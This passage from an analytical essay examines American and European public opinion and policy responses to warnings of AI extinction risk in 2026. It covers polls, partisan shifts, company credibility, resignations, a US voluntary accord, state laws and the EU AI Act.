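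The clearest change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Present bias does not explain this well, because both groups had heard the same predicted dates and there is no reason to think that liberals became more patient in three years. Kahan's account of cultural cognition fits better. By 2026 the Republican president was arguing against a slowdown and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the development of superintelligence, which gave each side a cue about what its own people thought.

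Despite the divide, majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said in the Associated Press poll that AI was developing too fast. Equal shares of people on the left and right told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which suggests that the most alarmed people come from both sides.

### Warnings of extinction and concern for present harms

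Some critics of extinction warnings fear that they distract from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the university's press release on the 2025 study.

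In these experiments, a few headlines were enough to raise concern about a future disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's brains don't respond to such threats. But the experiments measured only what people said after reading, and concern that arises within minutes may fade just as quickly.

Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe in every condition. YouGov's spring survey found the same pattern, with 63 per cent of Americans very concerned about deepfakes and 18 per cent about the end of the human race. This may reflect present bias, but it may also reflect judgments of probability, since deepfakes already exist and extinction may never happen. A perfectly patient person who multiplied each harm by its probability could worry more about either, depending on how she judged the odds.

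*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms. It notes that officials and funders might still neglect those harms, because their agendas, staff and budgets are limited in a way that a respondent's concern is not. For example, a regulator that assigns five of its ten inspectors to extinction risks has five left for everything else.

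### Company heads as messengers

Americans put little faith in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45 per cent had no trust at all in them, 29 per cent had "not so much" trust and 3 per cent had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether to develop more advanced AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of the companies.

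In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta gave away its models and stood to lose from strict rules against that. A warning can also advertise a company's product by implying that it is very powerful. Such motives make a warning weaker evidence of danger. If a company head would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, her warning would raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 1 per cent to only about 1.5 per cent.

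The heads of AI companies manage the danger they warn about, so distrust of them can make people more alarmed as well as less, as with the owners of nuclear reactors. This may be why so many Americans both distrust AI executives and worry about human survival. Trust in AI companies is therefore a poor guide to whether someone believes the danger is real.

A warning is harder to explain away when the speaker gives something up to make it. An employee who resigns loses a salary and often valuable shares, and can't expect to profit from new regulation. Besides the Anthropic researcher, at least two people at OpenAI had resigned with warnings by early October, including a manager who put the chance that everyone would die at 50 per cent. The Bulgarian news report *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* includes headlines about both.

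Large companies will always have a few employees who are unusually frightened. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm in a given year even if the danger is imaginary. At least one will do so in 95 per cent of years, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the news that somebody has quit. If a real danger would triple each person's chance of quitting, nine resignations in a year would be about 49 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were imaginary. That calculation assumes the nine decided independently, but colleagues who have argued about the subject for years probably didn't. Outsiders should also count those who stayed, many of whom have seen the same evidence.

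Companies can also express concern through actions that cost them money. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Holding back a finished product loses money, so it is better evidence of worry than a speech. The cancellation shows that OpenAI was worried about that model's behaviour, though not that its managers expected a catastrophe.

### Washington: a voluntary accord

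President Trump has said he opposes stricter regulation because the United States must keep its edge over China. Instead of a law, the White House has a voluntary accord, signed with the major AI companies in September 2026, that calls for internal and external reviews. Trump had already announced that he would create an "AI Force".

The argument about China concerns r and C, not w(T). Suppose American and Chinese companies each account for half the danger, and a slowdown would remove 40 per cent of the danger from any company that joined. If both countries slow down, r is 0.4. If only the United States does, r falls to 0.2, and if Chinese companies respond by speeding up and increase their half of the danger by 30 per cent, r falls to 0.05. The United States would also lose its lead, which raises C, so even a perfectly patient president who believed Hubinger might refuse to slow down alone.

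Officials who oppose slowing AI development because of China can test whether that is their real reason by asking whether they would accept a slowdown that both countries could verify. If China is their only objection, they should accept one and want to negotiate it. Officials who think the danger is imaginary, or who want the economic growth, will still refuse. The same test applies to voters. Nearly half of Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, but the question didn't mention an agreement, so their answers don't show whether they would support one.

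Rivalry with China matters less to the wider public. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Trump's handling of AI was also unpopular, with 67 per cent disapproving. If he is following public opinion, he is following that of his own voters, who were almost evenly divided in Politico's poll between a pause (44 per cent) and carrying on (40 per cent).

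### Congress and the states

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills to regulate AI, but once the House went into recess until November, ahead of the midterm elections, none was likely to pass soon. This delay is hard to interpret, because a busy legislature postpones many measures its members support and the political incentives to act on AI are weak. Among Americans, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A candidate who campaigned mainly on the risk of extinction would be appealing to the few voters who rank AI among their top issues.

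Candidates did talk about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, which became a prominent subject in several of the major races. Data centres are close to voters, who can see them, be annoyed by their noise and find out who approved them. Present bias may partly explain the attention they received, but so may availability and the fact that local officials can block a building but not a superintelligence.

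Voters may also disagree about who should act. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But the Fox News poll of the previous December found little agreement on who should do the regulating. Voters who agree that regulation is urgent but disagree about who should do it put less pressure on Congress than the headline figures suggest.

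Industry pressure is easier to document than impatience. In 2025 investors and AI executives set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In YouGov's spring survey, 31 per cent of Americans supported letting the federal government block such laws, 40 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent weren't sure.

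Some states legislated anyway. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that several large AI companies opposed. New York passed Bores's bill in a weakened form. These laws address disasters that have never happened, and California is home to most of the leading companies, so neither remoteness nor lobbying prevented legislation altogether. But lobbying probably made the laws cheaper to comply with, and a law with a small C is easier to pass whatever legislators think of the danger.

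Surveys of officials do little to separate these explanations. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. A majority of local policymakers supported government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved from minority to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. The Republican shift came within a year of the release of a product that anyone could try, which suggests that experience matters to officials as well as to voters. But local officials don't control the development of advanced AI, so they give up little by favouring oversight that somebody else would have to impose.

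### Europe and international talks

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, backed a cautious approach to the most powerful models. She also announced talks with leading AI companies and international work on testing and early warning.

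Other governments have mostly promised to cooperate. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN that AI cooperation would be "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council that month. Talks let governments respond while giving up almost nothing now, as present bias predicts, but a government that doubted it could do much alone would also start with talks.

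The delay before a predicted catastrophe can't explain why Europe has binding rules and the United States has a voluntary accord, because both governments heard the same warnings with the same dates. Differences in belief don't obviously explain it either, since Americans in Politico's poll were about as likely as Europeans to see a serious danger. Europe and the United States differ more in what they could lose by regulating. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so European rules fall mainly on foreign firms, and Europe has no lead over China to lose. Part of the difference also predates the recent warnings. The EU adopted its law in 2024, and much of it concerns ordinary uses such as hiring and credit, so the Commission's current powers to address catastrophic risks came partly from a law that politicians had passed for other reasons.
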